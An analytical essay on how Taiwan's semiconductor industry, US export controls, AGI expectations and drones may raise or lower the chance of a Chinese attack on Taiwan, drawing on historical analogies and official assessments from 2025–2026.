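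The silicon shield is the theory that the world's dependence on these chips protects Taiwan from attack. The Australian journalist Craig Addison coined the term around 2000. The researcher Jeremy Chiang explains in the USIP episode that Addison was thinking of computers and electronics in general, where Taiwan had a huge market share but no technological lead. People later applied the argument to advanced chips.

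The shield is supposed to deter China in two ways. War would cut off China's own supply of Taiwanese chips, which in the bargaining model raises its cost of fighting. The chips also give the United States a stronger reason to defend the island, which lowers China's chance of winning.

The chips would prevent an invasion only if China's decision were already close, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose control of Taiwan is worth 100 to China's leaders, and an invasion would succeed 70% of the time if the United States stayed out and 30% of the time if it fought. Without the chips, the United States would have a 50% chance of fighting, and China's expected losses from the war would be 45 on the same scale. With them, the United States would have a 70% chance of fighting, and China's expected losses would be 50. Invading is then worth 0.50 × 100 − 45 = 5 without the chips and 0.42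 × 100 − 50 = −8 with them, so the chips prevent a war. But if control of Taiwan were worth 200, invading would be worth 55 without the chips and 34 with them, and China would attack either way.

China's leaders may well value the island that highly. Xi Jinping told President Trump in May 2026 that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). He said this while bargaining, though, so he may have been exaggerating.

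China would also lose fewer AI chips than the theory assumes. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, China's leading technology company, in 2020, and American rules have since kept most of TSMC's best AI chips from Chinese buyers. These export controls weaken the shield, because China can't lose access to chips it already can't buy. China would still lose ordinary Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and machinery, and much other trade. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by 16.7% in the first year and American output by 6.7%. If economic losses deter China, most of the deterrence probably comes from the loss of trade in general.

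The American side of the argument has a different weakness. Chip plants need uninterrupted power, foreign machines and foreign materials, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. The Stimson Center reports that the war in Iran has already restricted the plants' helium supply, because Qatar, which makes 34% of the world's helium, had to stop production. A blockade or invasion would probably shut the plants within weeks, whoever won. The chips therefore give an American president a strong reason to prevent a war but a weaker reason to join one that has begun, because fighting would not restore chip production soon.

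Taiwan's diplomats cite the island's chip industry when they argue for American weapons. In AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026), one says that arming Taiwan serves American interests because it supplies the world with semiconductors. The argument has had mixed success. The United States cleared an $11 billion arms package in December 2025, but Trump has held back another worth $14 billion since May and called it a "negotiating chip".

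#### The example of cotton

The Confederacy had a similar theory in 1861. The South grew about three-quarters of the cotton British mills used, so many Southerners believed Britain would have to help them against the North. Senator James Hammond of South Carolina had declared in 1858 that "no power on earth dares to make war" on cotton. Southern planters held back their crop to pressure Britain.

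Britain stayed neutral in the American Civil War. Its warehouses were full of cotton after several large harvests, and its mills later bought more from India and Egypt. Hundreds of thousands of people in Lancashire lost work, but the British government still preferred shortages to a war with the United States. Northern mills also used Southern cotton, but that did not deter the North from fighting.

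Chips would be much harder to replace than cotton. Egyptian farmers could plant more cotton the next season, but an advanced chip plant takes years to build and needs engineers with rare skills. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so customers would feel the loss gradually. Britain also had no older commitment to the Confederacy, while the United States has armed Taiwan for decades and has allies in the region who watch how it treats its partners.

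The comparison is most useful as a warning against overconfidence. Southerners assumed Britain would help them because it depended on their cotton, and they were wrong. Taiwan would make the same mistake if it relied on its chips to bring help instead of buying mines, missiles and fuel reserves.

### The chips as a prize or a target

China might instead invade to take the plants. Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese state-linked think tank, said in 2022 that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Hers is one of the few public Chinese statements that support this theory, and it was an adviser's proposal for responding to sanctions, not an official plan.

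Seizing the plants would gain China little. They depend on Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits, and on foreign spare parts, chemicals and software, and these supplies would stop arriving. Many of the engineers might flee or refuse to work. In 2021 two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, to make the island "unwantable". The threat would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would wreck Taiwan's own economy. It would also be unnecessary if the plants would stop working after an invasion anyway.

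It makes more sense to think of the chips as something China could deny to the United States. If Taiwan's plants stopped, American companies would lose most of their new chips, while China would keep whatever it could make at home. Suppose American companies own 20 units of AI computing power and add 10 a year, 9 from Taiwan. China owns 4 and adds 2 a year, all from its own plants. The table shows what would happen after a war that stopped production in Taiwan but changed nothing else.

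| | American total | Chinese total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 4 | 5 to 1 |
| After one year without war | 30 | 6 | 5 to 1 |
| After one year of war | 21 | 6 | 3.5 to 1 |
| After three years without war | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| After three years of war | 23 | 10 | 2.3 to 1 |

A war would help China catch up, but slowly, and the example ignores damage to China's own chip plants and the sanctions that would surely follow. While China was catching up, the United States and its allies would also be building plants elsewhere as fast as they could.

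China has easier ways than invasion to hurt Taiwan's chipmakers. It controls nearly all of the supply of gallium and germanium, two minerals that chipmakers use, and the Stimson Center notes that its germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. It could also try sabotage or cyberattacks. A government that mainly wanted to slow American AI would probably try these before invading.

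### What happens as production moves abroad

TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona. Under a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies also committed to investing $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and their government committed another $250 billion in credit. The Trump administration wants American plants to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, a target Taiwan has called impossible. In May 2026, only one of TSMC's six planned Arizona plants was running.

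Many Taiwanese fear that the United States would care less about their island if it made its own chips. The Stimson Center reports that American pressure to move production has reduced their trust in the United States, but argues that closer ties between American and Taiwanese companies could strengthen the protection that chips give Taiwan. That is possible, but those business ties would give the United States a much weaker reason to defend Taiwan than its need for Taiwanese chips does. Taiwan keeps TSMC's newest technology and most of its research at home, so plants in Arizona would not soon end American dependence on the island.

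The two theories have opposite implications for moving production. Each new plant in Arizona makes an attack slightly more likely if dependence protects Taiwan, but less likely if China might attack to cut off America's chip supply, because the attack would be less useful.

They also differ on when the danger is greatest. If the shield is holding China back, China has reason to wait until the United States depends less on Taiwan's chips, but if China wants to deny the United States those chips, it has reason to attack before then. China has not attacked, which fits the shield somewhat better. But China may also be waiting because it thinks its army isn't ready, which fits equally well and has much better support.

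### Export controls as a cause of war

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It has sometimes loosened these controls. In December 2025, for example, Trump said the American chip designer Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

The latest change tightened the export controls. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects to put out major releases half as often if it loses this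 access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). Congress is considering further limits, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026).

China has also proposed export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export licences, including some for building models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public and does not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through a website or app. These limits are modest and do little to threaten American supplies. They matter to the risk of war mainly because each government is giving the other more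 reason to expect trade in AI to shrink.

In Dale Copeland's theory, a dependent state becomes dangerous when it expects to lose trade it needs. The loss of American oil gave Japan a deadline in 1941, and some people fear that the loss of chips could do the same to China. In both cases, a rival controls a product that a rising Asian power needs, tightens restrictions on it in steps, and gets its allies to join. The product also comes from a place the rising power might want to take. Chinese leaders may see the chip controls as an attempt to keep their country permanently weak.

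But China depends less on American chips than Japan did on American oil in 1941. A chip works for years, whereas a navy has to keep replacing the oil it burns. China also has its own producers, including Huawei and SMIC, whose chips are worse than Nvidia's but improving. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly even told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, apparently to help domestic producers.

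Conquering Taiwan would also do less to secure chips for China than conquering the Dutch East Indies did to secure oil for Japan. Japan could pump the oil once it had repaired the wells, but China could not run TSMC's plants without foreign suppliers.

Trade in most other goods remains open. In September, the United States and China extended their trade truce to 2027, according to Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). A war would end this trade, so China still has much to lose. China can also retaliate without fighting, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into motors and missiles. Its restrictions on them in 2025 helped bring about the truce.

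Finally, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Japan's leaders in 1941 could imagine that the United States would tire of a distant war and accept a settlement, without having to consider that Tokyo might be destroyed in the first hour.

The comparison therefore gives little reason to expect chip controls alone to start a war. They could still contribute by adding to Chinese resentment and by reducing what China would lose if Taiwan's plants stopped production. A much broader embargo, covering ordinary chips, energy or finance, would be more like the 1941 embargo. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' concern that the new curbs will strain relations, which is a much smaller danger than war.

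### If leaders think AGI is near

If China's leaders believed that AGI would soon decide the balance of power, they would have a stronger motive to deny chips to the United States. The motive would be strongest if they expected AGI in roughly two to six years and thought that the amount of computing power would determine who got it. If AGI were only a year away, cutting off chips would achieve little, because American companies would already have most of the chips they needed. In the invented example, they still have 3.5 times as much computing power as China after a year of war. Cutting off chips would also achieve little if AGI were fifteen years away, because new plants in other countries would have replaced Taiwan's long before then.

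China's leaders may not be trying to win a race to superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues have argued, but American rhetoric could change their minds. Their paper quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. A Chinese official who took these statements literally would have reason to worry about the next few years.

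Trump and Xi seem patient so far. Both went into their September summit thinking that time was on their side, according to The Star's *Trump and Xi Jinping head into Washington summit* (2026). They can't both be right, but while they both believe it, neither has a motive for a preventive attack. That could change suddenly if one side saw the other making rapid progress in AI.

AI could also make both sides too confident. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. If each side had secretly broken into the other's command networks before a crisis over Taiwan, each would know only about its own success, so both could expect to win.

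### Drones and the defence of an island

An invader of Taiwan has to cross at least 80 miles of water in ships, land on a few suitable beaches and keep supplying its troops by sea. Ships are large, slow and hard to hide, so cheap drones and missiles should help the defender. Ukraine had hardly any navy in 2022, but it used missiles and drone boats to push most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from its coast. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to use large numbers of uncrewed weapons to turn the strait into a "hellscape" for an invading fleet.

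War games with human players have simulated a Chinese invasion, though mostly with little AI. The Washington think tank CSIS ran one such game 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). China failed to conquer Taiwan in most runs, but the United States and Japan typically lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

China has advantages that Russia lacked. Its companies make most of the world's small drones, and in a long war it could produce far more than Taiwan. Taiwan would have to rely largely on the weapons it had stored, whereas Ukraine receives weapons by road and rail from its neighbours. China has also spent years preparing for the crossing. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) lists civilian ferries that can launch amphibious armoured vehicles, equipment for landing forces without a port, and dozens of hardened air bases.

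Drones and AI probably make an invasion harder, especially in its first days, when the ships are at sea. But a blockade would not require China to land anyone, and uncrewed ships and aircraft could help it watch the ports for months without risking many sailors. China might therefore respond to better beach defences by choosing a blockade, which would be less violent at first but could still lead to war if American ships tried to break it.

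Even a real advantage for Taiwan would deter China only if Chinese commanders recognised it. An American official told Reuters that China had concluded from the wars in Iran and Ukraine that an invasion would have to be quick. China might therefore wait until it was better prepared, or its generals might decide that a well-planned attack could avoid Russia's mistakes.

### What officials expect

In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Pacific, told the Senate that China might try to take Taiwan within six years. In 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said that Xi Jinping had ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027. Burns was describing an order to prepare, but many people treated 2027 as a date for war.

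The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 found that China was still progressing towards being able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan by 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). American intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that China's leaders did not then plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable. The agencies added that Chinese officials see an invasion as carrying "a high risk of failure", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). These assessments are compatible, since a government can build the means to invade without having decided to.

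By October, American officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters story, gives two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has removed so many generals that the Central Military Commission is down from seven members to two active ones, including Xi. China also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. If the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term, the officials expect China to consider force more seriously.

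Neither reason involves chips. The officials spoke anonymously and may have left things out, but if AI chips were pushing China towards an invasion or holding it back, they would probably come up in an explanation of its timing.

Others are more worried. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said in December that China could "launch something major" after the 2028 elections, according to Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Previews Reagan Forum as Taiwan Warns on China* (2026). On 5 December Paparo said China was growing more confident that it could take Taiwan. He has avoided treating 2027 as a deadline, and he expects any declaration of readiness to attack to be "more or less a political declaration", according to Altman's *China’s Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (2026). Chen wants American weapons and Paparo wants a larger budget, so both have an interest in stressing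 the threat, but they may still be right.

None of these assessments gives a probability, and more specific predictions have a poor record. In January 2023, General Mike Minihan of the US Air Force told his officers he had a gut feeling that they would fight China in 2025, which did not happen. Even if war is unlikely in any one year, the risk over ten years can be serious.

#### Aircraft, ships and summits

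Chinese military activity around Taiwan does not clearly show whether an invasion is becoming more or less likely. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell 2026) reports that Taiwan counted 294 Chinese military flights in November 2026, the most of any month that year. But this was 27% fewer than in November 2025 and 30% fewer than in November 2024. Taiwan counted none on 28 November, when it held local elections. Coast guard patrols have become more important, as *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* (Zhang 2026) found for the first half of the year.

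In early November China also assembled more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region without announcing an exercise. A senior Taiwanese official told Reuters that the vessels simulated attacks on cities, including Taiwan's, and called the drills "silent intimidation" (AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026)). China described its aircraft carrier's part as routine. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks the activity was probably several overlapping operations, not one coordinated exercise. A coordinated blockade exercise would be better evidence of preparation for war than separate operations that happened to overlap.

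Diplomacy has meanwhile improved. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their September summit in Washington launched official talks on AI (ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect, they agreed to draw up a plan for a stable relationship. Xi urged Trump to do the "right thing" on Taiwan and called for AI to remain under human control (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026). Chinese state media reported that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence (Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*, 2026). That has long been American policy, so the concession was smaller than it may sound. The disputes over chips remained unresolved (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), but they did not stop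 the two leaders from meeting.

The table lists the ways in which chips and AI could affect the chance of a Chinese attack.

| Mechanism | Effect on the chance of an attack | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China would lose chips and other trade | Lowers it | Fair for trade as a whole, weak for AI chips, which China can barely buy |
| The United States needs Taiwan's chips | Lowers it | Weak; the need is real, but may not make a president willing to fight |
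| China could capture the plants | Raises it | Very weak; the plants would probably not run |
| China could cut off American supplies | Raises it | Weak; the logic is sound, but there is little sign that China's leaders reason this way |
| Production moves to the United States | Either, depending on which theory is right | Weak |
| American export controls | Raise it slightly | Weak; the comparison with Japan fails on most points |
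| China's leaders think AGI is a few years away | Raises it | Very weak; little sign that they think so |
| AI and hidden cyberattacks make both sides overconfident | Raises it | Weak; theory only |
| Drones help to defend the beaches | Lowers the chance of an invasion | Fair; supported by the Black Sea, though China could build more drones |
| Drones make a blockade easier to maintain | Raises the chance of a blockade | Weak |
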